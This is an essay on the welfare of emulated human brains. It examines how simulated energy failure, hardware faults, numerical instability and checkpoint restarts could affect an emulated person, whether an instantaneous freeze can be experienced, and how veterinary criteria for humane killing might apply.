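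To reproduce a dying brain, an emulation needs to simulate electrical activity as well as detailed chemistry. *A Spatially Distributed Model of Brain Metabolism Highlights the Role of Diffusion* (2022) simulates how neurons and glia use fuel, but the neurons' activity is a function set in advance, which switches on after 2 minutes and off 3 minutes later. A model like this could run out of oxygen without producing any burst, because it has no voltage that can respond to the loss.

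An otherwise detailed model can also contain a fixed battery. Hübel and Dahlem describe a well-known model with five kinds of gated channel and changing ion concentrations. It also had a leak current that was carried by no particular ion and whose battery was fixed at −70 millivolts. They say this current dramatically affects the model's behaviour, and they had to alter the model before it matched their simpler one.

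The Oxford workshop's participants generally thought that an emulation would need levels 4 to 6, which span the whole table. A level-4 emulation couldn't have a terminal depolarization however it stopped. But builders have reasons unrelated to death to include ions. Hübel and Dahlem show that moderate changes in ion concentration can produce seizure-like bursts, so an emulation without ions might also get some of the living brain's behaviour wrong.

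### When a simulated body could cause the failure

In most of these simulations, a researcher turns off the pumps. An emulation's simulated body could also cause an energy failure, but only if it has a heart and lungs, their output sets the oxygen supply to each part of the brain, and that supply controls the pumps. If any of these links is missing, the simulated heart can stop and the brain will carry on as before. The 2011 model, for example, fixes the potassium concentration in the blood at 4 millimolar and has no variable for the heartbeat.

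Many emulations might have a body that only provides senses and movement, like the simulated bodies researchers give their worm models. A person emulated this way could drown in a virtual lake without any change in their brain's energy supply. Builders who wanted illness, exercise and breathing to feel realistic would have more reason to simulate how breathing and circulation supply the brain with energy. Drowning, choking or a heart attack could then set off the same sequence as in a biological brain.

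Simulating only part of the process by which a failing body shuts down the brain could be worse for the person than simulating all or none of it. Suppose the simulated body signals rising carbon dioxide to the brain, so the person feels desperate for air, but the brain's cells don't depend on oxygen. A biological person who can't breathe soon passes out, but the emulated person would stay awake and desperate for air until somebody changed the simulated body or stopped the emulation.

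## What computer crashes do to a running emulation

A computing fault, unlike a simulated energy failure, comes from outside the emulation's equations, so its effects depend on how the computer divides up the work. On most large simulators, losing a processor stops the whole run almost at once, which effectively freezes the emulation. Faults that leave the simulation running are more worrying, because the emulated brain continues with wrong or missing numbers.

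### How processors share a simulated brain

A large simulation splits its neurons among processors. NEST is a widely used simulator of spiking networks. According to NEST's *Guide to parallel computing*, it divides each neuron's number by the number of processes and assigns the neuron to the process whose number is the remainder. With 128 processes, neurons 5, 133 and 261 all go to process 5.

The processes don't have to exchange data at every time step. A spike takes a while to reach the next cell, and the shortest such delay in the network is the minimum delay. No neuron can affect another in less time than that, so each process can safely advance its own neurons alone for that long. NEST's *Running simulations* describes the resulting loop. If the time step is 0.1 milliseconds and the minimum delay is 0.5, every process does the following:

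1. It updates its own neurons for five steps.
2. It sends out the spikes they fired and receives everyone else's.
3. It delivers the incoming spikes to its neurons and starts again.

NEURON, which simulates cells in more detail, works on the same principle. According to its manual, the machines exchange spikes through a collective operation that can't finish until every machine has contributed. The simulation is therefore synchronous, meaning that no part of the brain gets more than one minimum delay ahead of any other.

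### Losing one processor

If a processor crashes halfway through an interval, the others still finish updating their own neurons correctly, because nothing the crashed processor was calculating could have reached those neurons yet. They then start the collective operation and wait for the crashed processor's contribution, which never arrives. The surviving neurons advance by at most a millisecond or so after the crash, and none of them runs with missing input.

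NEURON's manual describes a timeout for this situation, because a run would otherwise "wait forever in a collective". The code, in *nrntimeout.cpp*, sets an alarm that goes off every 20 seconds by default and aborts the whole run if simulated time hasn't moved since the previous alarm. A hung simulation therefore lasts between 20 and 40 seconds of real time, during which no time passes for the simulated brain. *nrn_timeout on some large and long simulations* (Ho, 2021) describes what may be a real case, in which a memory error partway through an eight-core run of about 300 cells seemed to set off the timeout.

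This behaviour is normal for programs built on MPI, the standard that most large simulators use for communication. *Fault-Aware Non-Collective Communication Creation and Reparation in MPI* (2022) notes that the standard doesn't specify what surviving processes do after a failure, and that the best outcome it provides for is an orderly shutdown. The effects of programming mistakes are less predictable. According to NEST's documentation, calling certain functions on only some of the processes can cause a deadlock or, at worst, a simulation that finishes with nonsensical results.

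Builders can also keep an emulation running after a processor fails. *Implicit Actions and Non-blocking Failure Recovery with MPI* (2022) describes an extension to MPI that lets the remaining processors detect the failure, agree on their current state and resume. If they resumed without restoring the neurons that the failed processor was simulating, the emulated person would live with part of their brain missing for the rest of the run.

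How bad that would be depends on which neurons the processor held. With the way NEST distributes neurons, losing one process in a thousand would remove about every thousandth neuron from every region, with excitatory and inhibitory cells lost in roughly the same proportion. The person might not notice. If each processor held a block of neighbouring tissue instead, the loss would be more like a sudden stroke, but without dying cells or a depolarization wave.

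### Real-time machines

SpiNNaker is a machine designed in Manchester to run brain models in real time. To keep pace, each of its small processors, or cores, starts the next step on its own timer, whether or not the others are ready. A lost message or core therefore doesn't stop the rest of the simulation.

*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation of the 77,169 neurons under about a square millimetre of the surface of sensory cortex. Ten seconds of brain activity took ten seconds to compute. Shortly before the end of each 0.1-millisecond step, each processor core throws away any spikes it hasn't processed. One core examined in the paper could handle about 26 spikes per step, which was enough except at the peaks of the network's own rhythms.

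The SpiNNaker version with random background input lost 0.76 percent of its synaptic events compared with a slower NEST run that dropped nothing, and the version with constant input lost 2.98 percent. The second figure is less reliable because the NEST run used random input. In the random-input version, firing rates, firing irregularity and correlations between cells all matched NEST well. An emulation on such a machine would lose a few spikes throughout its life, which is probably harmless at this rate. A larger loss might not be, especially if it fell mainly on inhibitory signals. In one stretch of the NEST run, inhibitory spikes peaked at 38 per step and excitatory spikes at 55. Rhodes and colleagues send the inhibitory spikes to one core but split the excitatory spikes between two. If the inhibitory core had the same limit of 26 per step, it would lose a larger share of its spikes.

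Spikes can also be lost between chips. When a link is busy, the router retries, then tries a detour, and drops the message if both fail, according to *Breaking the millisecond barrier on SpiNNaker*. Rowley, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2018), in *SpiNNTools*, describe software that catches a dropped message and sends it later. The hardware can hold only one dropped message, so if the router drops a second before the software has collected the first, the second is lost. The software counts these losses and reports them at the end of the run, when the emulation has already run without those spikes.

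A dead core is a bigger loss. When a core enters an error state, SpiNNaker's software treats the run as failed and signals the surviving cores to stop. But in a run of fixed length, it checks for errors only after the scheduled time has passed, so the other cores keep running until then. Rhodes and colleagues put 64 neurons, less than 0.1 percent of their circuit, on each core that updates neurons, so losing one of these cores would be trivial for the circuit as a whole. They also use separate cores to process those neurons' incoming signals, including one just for inhibition. If the inhibition core died, its 64 neurons could keep firing with no new inhibition to restrain them, which might disturb the surrounding tissue more than if they had gone silent.

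If a whole circuit board lost power, about 9,200 neurons, roughly an eighth of the model, would vanish at once. They would stay missing until the run ended or someone intervened, which is easily long enough for the emulated brain to experience the loss.

### Analogue chips losing power

Some brain-inspired chips represent each simulated voltage as a real voltage on a tiny capacitor instead of calculating it as a number. The circuit's physics changes these voltages continuously, without a step-by-step update rule, so there is no last completed step when the chip loses power. The supply voltage sags, the transistors stop behaving as designed, and the stored voltages drift at different speeds.

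At the speed of a living brain, this would usually be over too quickly to feel. But analogue chips often run much faster than biology. Neurons on BrainScaleS, a system developed in Heidelberg, run a thousand times faster or more. If its power supply took one millisecond to collapse, its neurons would go through about a second of biological time.

A failing power supply is the computing fault most like a brain losing its fuel, because on this kind of chip the supply also keeps the emulated cells charged. It still wouldn't reproduce the sequence of events in a dying brain, since the chip has no potassium to leak out and no ion pumps to fail. The cells would fire a last burst if the circuit's design made the firing threshold fall faster than their voltages, and they would go silent if it fell more slowly.

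### Faulty arithmetic

A core can also keep running but compute wrong results. In *Migrate Computation, Not Data*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study permanent faults in the part of a core that updates neurons. In their example, one bit of the arithmetic unit is stuck at 1, so the same error enters every update. The neuron's voltage drifts from its correct value, the neuron fires too early, and its timing error grows as the run continues. The mistimed spikes then disturb other neurons.

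Such faults are close to inevitable on large machines. If each core has a 0.1 percent chance of developing one, the chance of at least one fault among 4,096 cores is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 98 percent. Small numbers of bad cores may do little harm, though. When Cao and colleagues injected faults into a spiking network that classifies images, they had to damage 30 percent of the cores to cut its accuracy by more than half. With more than 40 percent damaged, its accuracy was close to chance. Other chip designs are far more fragile. Cao and colleagues cite a study of one in which faults in 0.012 percent of the elements halved accuracy.

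Classification accuracy is a crude measure of what a brain would undergo. A core that makes a patch of neighbouring cells fire too easily could act like the starting point of an epileptic seizure, and an image test wouldn't show whether that was frightening.

The timing of the damage also matters. In *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), researchers fixed 10 or 30 percent of a network's synapses at their extreme values. Accuracy fell much further if the faults came after training than if they were there from the start, because the trained network had no chance to adapt. An emulation copied from an adult brain is already trained. It might adapt if its synapses could still change, but the person would have to live through the adjustment.

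Cao and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't interrupt the run. A healthy core takes over the arithmetic while the faulty one keeps storing its neurons' data. In simulations of a 1,024-core chip, this kept every affected neuron running even when half the cores had failed. The repair restores the update rule, but any errors that built up before the diagnosis stay in the state.

### Silent corruption of memory

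Hardware sometimes returns a wrong value without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The best published rates come from training large AI models, since nobody has run an emulation of comparable size. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical errors or silent corruption caused 5.5 percent of the interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs.

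Meta's figure works out to one event per 144,000 GPU-days. A mouse emulation on four to seven chips would have one every 50 to 100 years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so an emulation with 1,200 times as many chips would have one every two to four weeks. These are rough estimates, because an emulation would use its chips differently and the rates leave out unnoticed corruption.

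What a flipped bit does depends on where it lands. A computer commonly stores a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the power of two, and the rest for the digits. Take the leaky integrate-and-fire cell that moves 5 percent of the way back towards −70 millivolts every millisecond and fires at −50. If its voltage is −65:

| Bit that flips | New voltage (millivolts) | What the cell does |
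|---|---|---|
| Last digit | −65.000008 | Nothing noticeable |
| Lowest bit of the power | −32.5 | Fires one false spike and resets |
| Sign | +65 | Fires one false spike and resets |
| Second-highest bit of the power | About −10²¹ | Stays silent for about 0.9 seconds |

No living cell could reach the last value, but the leak returns the simulated cell to its normal range within a second. One false spike or one silent cell is well within the variation of a normal brain. A wrong synapse strength lasts longer because nothing automatically corrects it.

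Hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a campaign that injected faults into a GPU's logic over more than three million simulator hours. The resulting errors included zeros, infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), and most of the bit-flip errors changed several bits at once.

NaN is the strangest of these because any sum that includes it also comes out as NaN. A leaky integrate-and-fire cell whose voltage becomes NaN never fires again, because the test for whether its voltage is above the threshold always comes out false. The damage goes no further if cells exchange only spikes. In more detailed models, NaN can also spread between neighbouring cells through direct electrical connections or through the ions in the fluid around them.

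Suppose NaN spreads by one 0.1-millimetre compartment per 0.1-millisecond step. It would cross 15 centimetres of brain in 150 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than a depolarization wave. The cells it reached would have no defined voltage, a state no biological brain can be in, and they wouldn't depolarize or burst. The spread would take about as long as noticing a flash, so it would be hard to distinguish from a freeze. The program might keep calculating NaN indefinitely, and NEURON's timeout wouldn't catch this because simulated time would still be advancing.

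### Too large a time step

A simulation can also destroy its own numbers on perfectly good hardware. The leaky cell again shows how. With no input, each step of length Δt multiplies its distance from rest by

1 − Δt/τ

where τ is its time constant of 20 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond step gives 0.95, and the cell settles down. A 50-millisecond step gives −1.5, so a cell 10 millivolts above rest goes to 15 below, then 22.5 above. At that point it passes its threshold and fires a spike that has nothing to do with its input. The simulation is stable only if the step is shorter than 2τ.

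In more realistic cells, the time constant τ isn't fixed. It equals the membrane's capacitance divided by its conductance, and conductance rises sharply during a spike. In the classical Hodgkin-Huxley cell, conductance reaches roughly 30 millisiemens per square centimetre, with a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so τ falls to about 0.03 milliseconds. The longest safe step with this simple method is then about 0.07 milliseconds, so NEST's default of 0.1 would be too long. More careful methods avoid the problem, but some still rely on assumptions about the tissue. According to NEURON's manual, a simpler method is acceptable for direct electrical connections, on the assumption that they are fairly weak.

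How long the brain would spend in this condition depends on the model. If a model cell has no artificial reset, nothing stops the error from growing. An error that grows 1.5-fold every 0.1 milliseconds passes the largest number a computer can normally store after about 0.17 seconds, and NaN soon follows. The voltages reached before then, such as a billion millivolts, correspond to nothing in biology, and the episode is probably too short to be much of an experience.

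Cells that reset are more worrying because they keep producing false spikes until the run ends. Enough of them could push a network into runaway excitation, which resembles a generalised seizure much more than a crash. Even if a full seizure weren't felt, the build-up to it, or a seizure confined to one region, could be frightening.

Runaway excitation slows a synchronous simulator down but doesn't stop it. On NEST's mailing list, a user asked for a way to halt a simulation that had become extremely slow, possibly for this reason, and a developer filed a request for a proper stopping mechanism. The slowness would help an emulated person, because less of the seizure would run before an operator stopped it. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, a 2018 paper, reports that large simulations at the time took hundreds of seconds to compute one second of brain activity.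 At 300 to one, if an operator took a minute to react, the seizure would run for a fifth of a second of the person's time, compared with a full minute on a real-time machine.

### Restarts from checkpoints

After a crash, operators normally restart from the last checkpoint. In the NEURON simulator, for example, the *SaveState* function saves the simulated time, voltages, ion concentrations, synapse strengths and spikes not yet delivered. It works only if all the cells have reached the same simulated time, which is easier to guarantee on a synchronous machine. NEURON's *BBSaveState* can also restart a model on a different number of processors, so a run can continue after losing one.

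A person restored after a crash remembers nothing that happened since the last checkpoint and lives through that stretch again. *KaMPIng* (2024) predicts a hardware failure every 30 to 60 minutes on upcoming large systems. Suppose a real-time emulation fails every 45 minutes and saves a checkpoint every 10. On average, each crash comes 5 minutes after a checkpoint, so the person lives through about 5 minutes twice for every 45 minutes of running. There is little to object to in this if those minutes were pleasant or boring.

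The setup determines whether the second pass is identical to the first. NEURON's documentation says a restored run is meant to give the same result if the simulation is deterministic, but calls this "more an experimental question than an assertion". NEST gives the same results if the number of virtual processes and the random seeds stay the same. Live input from a camera or a conversation would make the second pass different. Philosophers disagree about whether running the same states twice produces two experiences or one, but a prudent operator would count both passes.

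Repetition becomes serious when a fault is distressing and the restart is automatic. Suppose a script restores the last checkpoint, from 30 seconds before the fault, every time the run fails. Twenty restarts make the person relive the same 30 seconds for 10 minutes in total. If each run also includes 5 seconds of distress before the program halts, the restarts add 100 seconds of distress. The person wouldn't dread the next restart, because they wouldn't remember the earlier runs.

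A random bit flip is unlikely to happen again at the same moment, so restarting usually works. A time step that is too large or a mistake in the program will cause the same failure whenever the same states recur. A faulty machine may also fail again if the job returns to it. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that silent corruption affected about 1 in 1,000 of Meta's machines, so moving to different hardware should often help. A script that stopped after two similar failures would prevent most repeated failures.

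The checkpoint itself may be corrupted. Silent corruption can go unnoticed for a long time, and the 32,000-GPU job's operators often had to investigate numerical errors by hand. If an emulation saved its state every 10 minutes and nobody noticed the corruption for an hour, about six checkpoints would contain it. Restoring any of them would start the person in the corrupted state, with no normal experience first. An operator who tried them in turn, newest first, could do this up to six times.

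Operators can avoid much of this by inspecting a checkpoint before running it. Without applying the update rule, a program can search the saved numbers for NaN, impossible voltages or synapse strengths that have jumped since the previous save. Runaway excitation is harder to spot in a single snapshot because each voltage may be normal on its own, but a record of recent firing rates saved with it would show the problem.

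## Whether an instantaneous stop can be experienced

A freeze, like most crashes on large simulators, stops an emulation without setting off a dying sequence. The argument that the person feels nothing of the stop has two premises:

1. Experience depends on activity that takes place over time.
2. A freeze adds no activity to what the emulation has already done.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. Suppose two computers run the same emulation with the same input, and an operator freezes one of them after the millionth step. Up to then, both computers have calculated the same states in the same order. The person on the running computer has felt no stop, because there hasn't been one. If the same activity always comes with the same experience, the person on the frozen computer hasn't felt one by that step either, and afterwards the frozen computer does nothing that could support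 an experience.

This applies only to the stop itself. An emulation that knows about the stop in advance may dread it, and that dread is an ordinary experience it has while still running.

The first premise is more open to dispute. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) defends a version of it, which he calls the supervenience thesis, that what someone experiences at a given time depends entirely on what their brain is doing at that time. His evidence is that stimulating part of the brain can cause a pain or a visual experience at that moment, and that the EEG changes along with mental activity.

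Noticing a loss takes a working brain, though people may imagine being switched off as a jolt or as everything going dark. Even a working brain can miss a loss. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, an essay in favour of uploading, describes stroke patients who lose the whole left side of their body and visual world and often don't realise that anything is missing.

### Experiences that take time to form

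A 0.1-millisecond time step is surely too short to contain a thought or a pain, so a freeze will usually interrupt an experience that is still forming. The person might conceivably feel the interruption.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) reviews evidence that perception comes in separate frames. In one experiment, Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines containing small sideways shifts. If two shifts in opposite directions came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and people saw neither. But with three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain collects visual information for about 450 milliseconds and then updates the experience all at once.

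If an emulation copied this feature, a freeze at a random moment would fall, on average, about 225 milliseconds into a window. The person would never see anything that had arrived since the window opened. For example, someone frozen 200 milliseconds after the first shift would never see that shift, even if no second shift was coming to cancel it.

If each frame lasts until the next one replaces it, like the picture on an LCD screen, a freeze would make the last completed frame a little shorter than usual. If there are gaps between frames, the freeze might come when the person is already briefly unconscious. Herzog and colleagues write as if there are gaps, though Mogensen thinks their evidence doesn't support this. Either way, the emulation could not build a frame that represented the interruption, because that would take processing after the freeze.

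The evidence for frames is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Mogensen, for a different purpose, imagines a mind that feels a constant pain for exactly a second and then abruptly stops existing. At every instant of that second, however close to the end, the mind feels the same pain, so there's no reason to think it also experiences the ending.

### A state stored in the middle of a pain

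If an operator freezes an emulated person in agony, the last thing they feel is agony, and the computer still stores numbers describing a brain in that state. A natural worry is that the person remains in agony for as long as those numbers exist.

Maudlin's paper includes a useful thought experiment, though it wasn't about shutdown. He imagines a clockwork computer called Klara, which runs a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. A second machine, Olympia, has an arm that travels along the troughs, filling and emptying them exactly as Klara would. The arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so by itself it isn't really computing anything. Maudlin therefore adds a copy of Klara for each trough, jammed by a wooden block in the state Klara would have reached at that point. If the water in a trough were at the wrong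 level, a float would pull the block away and that copy would take over.

With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it counts as running the program. But on this run the water levels are as expected, and none of the copies moves. The computational theory of consciousness therefore implies that Olympia has a toothache with the copies but not without them, even though the physical activity is the same. Maudlin finds this unacceptable and concludes that running the right program isn't enough for consciousness.

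Each jammed copy is a complete machine stopped in one of the states that make up a toothache, much like a frozen emulation. Maudlin thinks the copies contribute nothing to Olympia's experience because nothing happens in them. On the theory he attacks, a conscious system must be performing a computation, so a jammed copy by itself has no experience either. Both views therefore imply that a frozen emulation experiences nothing, although they differ on Olympia.

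Maudlin's critics don't support the stored-state worry either. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) denies that Olympia computes, because the input isn't an active cause of what the machine does. *Conscious Computations* distinguishes an algorithm from the computations that carry it out, and treats a computation as a change from an input to an output. On either account, a file on a disk isn't computing. Maudlin himself requires the steps of a computation to be physical changes, so he denies that a rock on a table computes just because time passes. For the same reason, a file doesn't compute by going from "stored at noon" to "stored at one minute past noon".

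A frozen computer can still be physically active, because ordinary working memory recharges its cells many times a second while the power is on. Someone might argue that this activity keeps the pain going. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, suggest a way to test this. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends partly on how a system's own parts would respond to a disturbance. If you raise a simulated neuron's voltage past its threshold in a running emulation, the neuron fires and affects the neurons it connects to. In a frozen emulation, recharging preserves the new voltage in memory, but the neuron doesn't fire. Kanai and Ma also say that a static file of a brain's wiring fails their requirements.

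None of this strictly disproves the stored-state view, but anyone who accepts it has as much reason to worry about backups as about freezes. A checkpoint saved during a headache would have a headache until someone deleted it, and copying the file would presumably create a second one.

### Theories that tie consciousness to hardware

Some theories, the best known of which is integrated information theory (IIT), hold that an emulation's experience depends on the machine that runs it. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from features they think every experience has, such as being integrated, and work out what a physical system would need to support them. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the theory's measure, Φ, as capturing how much the whole system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. IIT implies that heaps of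 sand and networks in which signals travel only forward are not conscious.

Ordinary computers probably don't do much better. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analysed pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, in which one system, a basic computer, perfectly simulated the other. According to IIT, the two could function identically without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, regardless of its software.

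If integrated information theory is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer has no human-like experience for a freeze to interrupt. Biological naturalism, which Seth discusses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, has a similar implication if consciousness requires features of living cells such as metabolism. These theories give no reason to prefer a freeze to other ways of stopping the emulation, because they imply that no method would hurt.

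IIT has a different implication for a chip whose physical circuits are connected like a brain. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. In IIT, consciousness depends on the power of a system's parts to affect each other, which they could have even while they are quiet. Experience in a silent chip therefore seems possible, and if it is, the first premise is false for that kind of hardware. Silencing the chip might not end the experience if its circuits stayed ready to respond, but cutting the power should, because the circuits could no longer affect each other.

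Kanai and Ma challenge IIT's conclusion about ordinary computers. They question whether the hardware elements are the right units to analyse, and whether a system can be conscious at only one level of description, as IIT assumes. If they are right, an emulation on an ordinary computer could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, and the argument about a freeze would apply to it in full.

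### Brains that stop and start again

Surgeons can stop a human brain's activity and start it again. For aneurysms deep in the brain and for some heart operations, they cool the patient, in some cases to about 10 °C, and stop the heart and the blood flow for up to an hour. According to Hayworth, all communication between neurons stops at that temperature. Surgeons have used the technique since the late 1950s, and Hayworth mentions hundreds of reports of patients who later led high-functioning lives.

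Hypothermic arrest is good evidence that a brain can keep a person's memories and abilities while inactive. It is much weaker evidence about how stopping feels, because the patients are under anaesthetic and cooling shuts the brain down gradually.

People who black out suddenly are a closer match. Some of the men in the neck-cuff experiments denied that they had lost consciousness at all, and the students who fainted completely couldn't remember falling. So people can lose consciousness without noticing it, though these people could have felt something and forgotten it. Their brain activity also took several seconds to fail, whereas a freeze takes no simulated time.

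A restarted emulation could tell us less about the stop than a patient whose brain activity was interrupted. The patient's brain goes through the interruption and might keep some trace of it. The emulation would resume from a state saved at or before the stop, so it would report feeling nothing whatever the stop had been like. Because no emulation's testimony could confirm that a freeze is unfelt, the case for that claim has to rest on argument.

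### Harm without experience

Even if a freeze can't be felt, it might still be bad for the emulation. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us. He held that everything good or bad for us consists in experience, and that we can't experience death because we no longer exist once it comes. His argument fits a freeze better than most human deaths, since people often suffer while they are dying.

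The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a well-known modern version of this argument. Someone who dies painlessly at 30 may lose 50 good years, and that is a loss even if they never feel it. By the same reasoning, an emulation that faces nothing but agony might benefit from being stopped.

How much a frozen emulation loses depends on what happens to its saved state. If someone restarts it after a year, it misses a year with its friends but still has the rest of its life ahead. If someone wipes the only copy, it loses the rest of its life. The emulation would feel nothing even if this happened long after the freeze, so a pause can become a death without any change in what the emulation experiences.

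This assumes that the restarted emulation is the same person. Hayworth would say it is, because he thinks a person consists mainly of their memories, skills and habits, and the saved state contains all of these. Kanai and Ma say only that pausing and resuming raises questions about continuity, which they treat as separate from whether the running system is conscious.

### Running speed and felt duration

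A freeze takes no simulated time, but a terminal state does, and how long it lasts in real time depends on how fast the emulation runs. The table also shows how much simulated time passes if someone takes a minute to respond.

| Running speed | Clock time for a 30-second terminal state | Simulated time during a one-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| One-thousandth of normal | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.06 seconds |
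| Normal | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| A thousand times normal | 30 milliseconds | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If the state is painful, the pain seems equally bad at all three speeds, since the person goes through the same states each time. A report on animals' experience of time from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, supports counting pain by the states a subject goes through. According to the report, an animal's rate of experience determines how many moments of pain a painful event contains. The report puts the chance of morally relevant differences in how species experience time at about 70 percent.

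Mogensen thinks that how long a pain feels doesn't matter in itself. He imagines that tiny probes record the neural activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life at different speeds, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Many people think her experiences are equally good or bad for her in every run, because she couldn't tell the runs apart.

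Mogensen replies by comparing a mind that feels a constant pain for one second with a mind that feels the same pain for two seconds. Each instant t in the first can be matched with the instant 2t in the second, and the matched instants feel exactly alike. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse, so two pains can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

He also asks what felt duration could consist of. One theory is that an event feels long when we think fast compared with what is happening around us, which might explain why accidents and some near-death experiences seem drawn out. But a pain doesn't seem worse just because the person is thinking faster.

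Another theory measures pain by the number of perceptual frames, but Mogensen sees only a speculative reason why that number would matter in general. Pain might come in short bursts separated by unconscious gaps, so that more frames would fill more of the time with pain. If each burst lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 30, closing the gaps would make the pain at most 1 + 30/10 = 4 times worse, far less than a thousand times. Even this account measures pain by how much clock time it fills.

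Defenders of felt duration can also point out that every run of Simone's life is the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, does not specify how long a step takes. Mogensen thinks this is a limitation of the model, since conscious experience takes place in time.

If clock time is what matters, the slow emulation's terminal state is a thousand times worse than the normal one. But this view has a problem when the machine slows down by waiting between steps. A reader who commented on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's online summary of the paper, points out that a slower processor clock only lengthens these waits, and thinks they matter no more than time spent unconscious.

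Suppose an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the computer needs 2 milliseconds to calculate each one. At one-thousandth speed, each step takes 100 milliseconds, so the computer is idle for 98 of them. Over the 8 hours and 20 minutes, it calculates for only 10 minutes, the same time it would take if it never waited. During each idle period, the emulation is in the same condition as in a freeze.

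It is therefore hard to believe both that a freeze is empty and that this slow emulation suffers a thousand times as much. If the idle periods contain pain, a freeze looks like an idle period that never ends. Anyone who says that an experience continues through short gaps but not long ones needs a reason for where they put the limit. Maudlin raises the same issue with a more extreme case, a computer that performs one cycle every 1,000 years and is in pieces for the other 999. On the computational theory, it would still have its conscious episode, spread over billions of years. He finds this exceedingly odd but can't turn that into an objection.

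Mogensen's comparison of one and two seconds doesn't settle the matter, because the pain he imagines is continuous. The clock-time view is more plausible for an analogue chip whose voltages change more slowly, with no idle periods. For digital emulations, felt duration seems the better guide, though this is quite uncertain.

### Time to intervene

If an emulation runs at a thousandth of real speed, an hour's delay adds only 3.6 seconds of simulated time. The operator could call a colleague, examine the emulation and still freeze it near the start of a 30-second terminal state. But if the amount of pain depends on clock time rather than simulated time, that hour is an hour of pain, so the operator shouldn't take longer than necessary.

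If an emulation ran at a thousand times normal speed, a 30-second terminal state would be over before an operator saw the warning. A state that didn't end by itself would be much worse. An emulated person might be desperate for air in a model whose cells never run out of oxygen. If the operator took one minute to respond, the person would have felt that way for nearly 17 hours.

Even people who mostly agree with Mogensen have reason to attend to fast emulations first. In his summary, he puts the chance of morally relevant differences in animals' subjective experience of time at 10 to 30 percent. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that felt duration is the right measure for emulations and a 90 percent chance that clock time is. They should then treat a minute of distress at a thousand times normal speed as equivalent to about 101 minutes at normal speed (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9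 × 1). This assumes that the two measures can share a scale.

Slowing a distressed emulation to gain time is riskier than freezing it. If the harm of pain depends on how long it seems to last, slowing the emulation is harmless, but if it depends on clock time, slowing makes the pain worse. Freezing avoids this risk on either view, as long as the stored state isn't itself an experience.

For fast emulations, a program would have to trigger the freeze. It could monitor things that are easy to measure, such as falling simulated oxygen or runaway firing, and wouldn't need to detect distress directly. It could be oversensitive, because a person frozen by a false alarm would feel no time pass, and an operator could restart the emulation after checking it.

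## What makes a killing humane

Veterinarians have long had to choose between methods of killing animals that cannot report what they feel. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) convened its first panel on the subject in 1963. The panel's current guidelines, AVMA (2020), are the ninth edition. The AVMA planned to start working groups on the next revision in spring 2026 and expected them to take two to three years.

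### The criteria for animals

The panel weighs fourteen criteria. Four of them bear most directly on the animal:

- how little pain and distress the method causes
- how long the animal takes to lose consciousness
- how reliably the method works
- whether its effect is irreversible

Most of the others concern staff, equipment, the law and the environment, including whether the body could poison a scavenger. The panel also discusses handling at length, because capture, restraint and unfamiliar surroundings can frighten an animal before the killing begins. Rats become agitated when placed in a strange chamber, even if it contains only ordinary air.

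Only the conscious part of dying can involve suffering. In *A Good Death?*, a report on an expert meeting in Newcastle, Hawkins, Prescott and colleagues (2016) state that the time from unconsciousness to death has no bearing on welfare, provided the animal doesn't wake up. By this standard, a depolarization wave in an unconscious brain does not make a method less humane.

An animal that can't move may still be conscious. The AVMA panel therefore rejects drugs that paralyse the muscles without affecting the cortex, unless the animal is already unconscious. Heavy sedation isn't enough either. The panel cites a test in which cattle didn't reach surgical anaesthesia even at 55 to 88 times the dose of the sedative xylazine needed to make them lie down.

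The criteria can conflict, most often when a faster method is also more frightening. The panel suggests thinking of suffering as severity × incidence × duration, and says that a slower, gentle death is generally better than a quick, more distressing one. On an invented scale where unease scores 1 and terror scores 10, a gas that makes every animal uneasy for 60 seconds scores 60, and one that terrifies every animal for 10 seconds scores 100. If terror scores only 5, the second gas scores 50 and becomes the better choice. Nobody can measure the right ratio of terror to unease, and the panel accepts that veterinarians will disagree about it.

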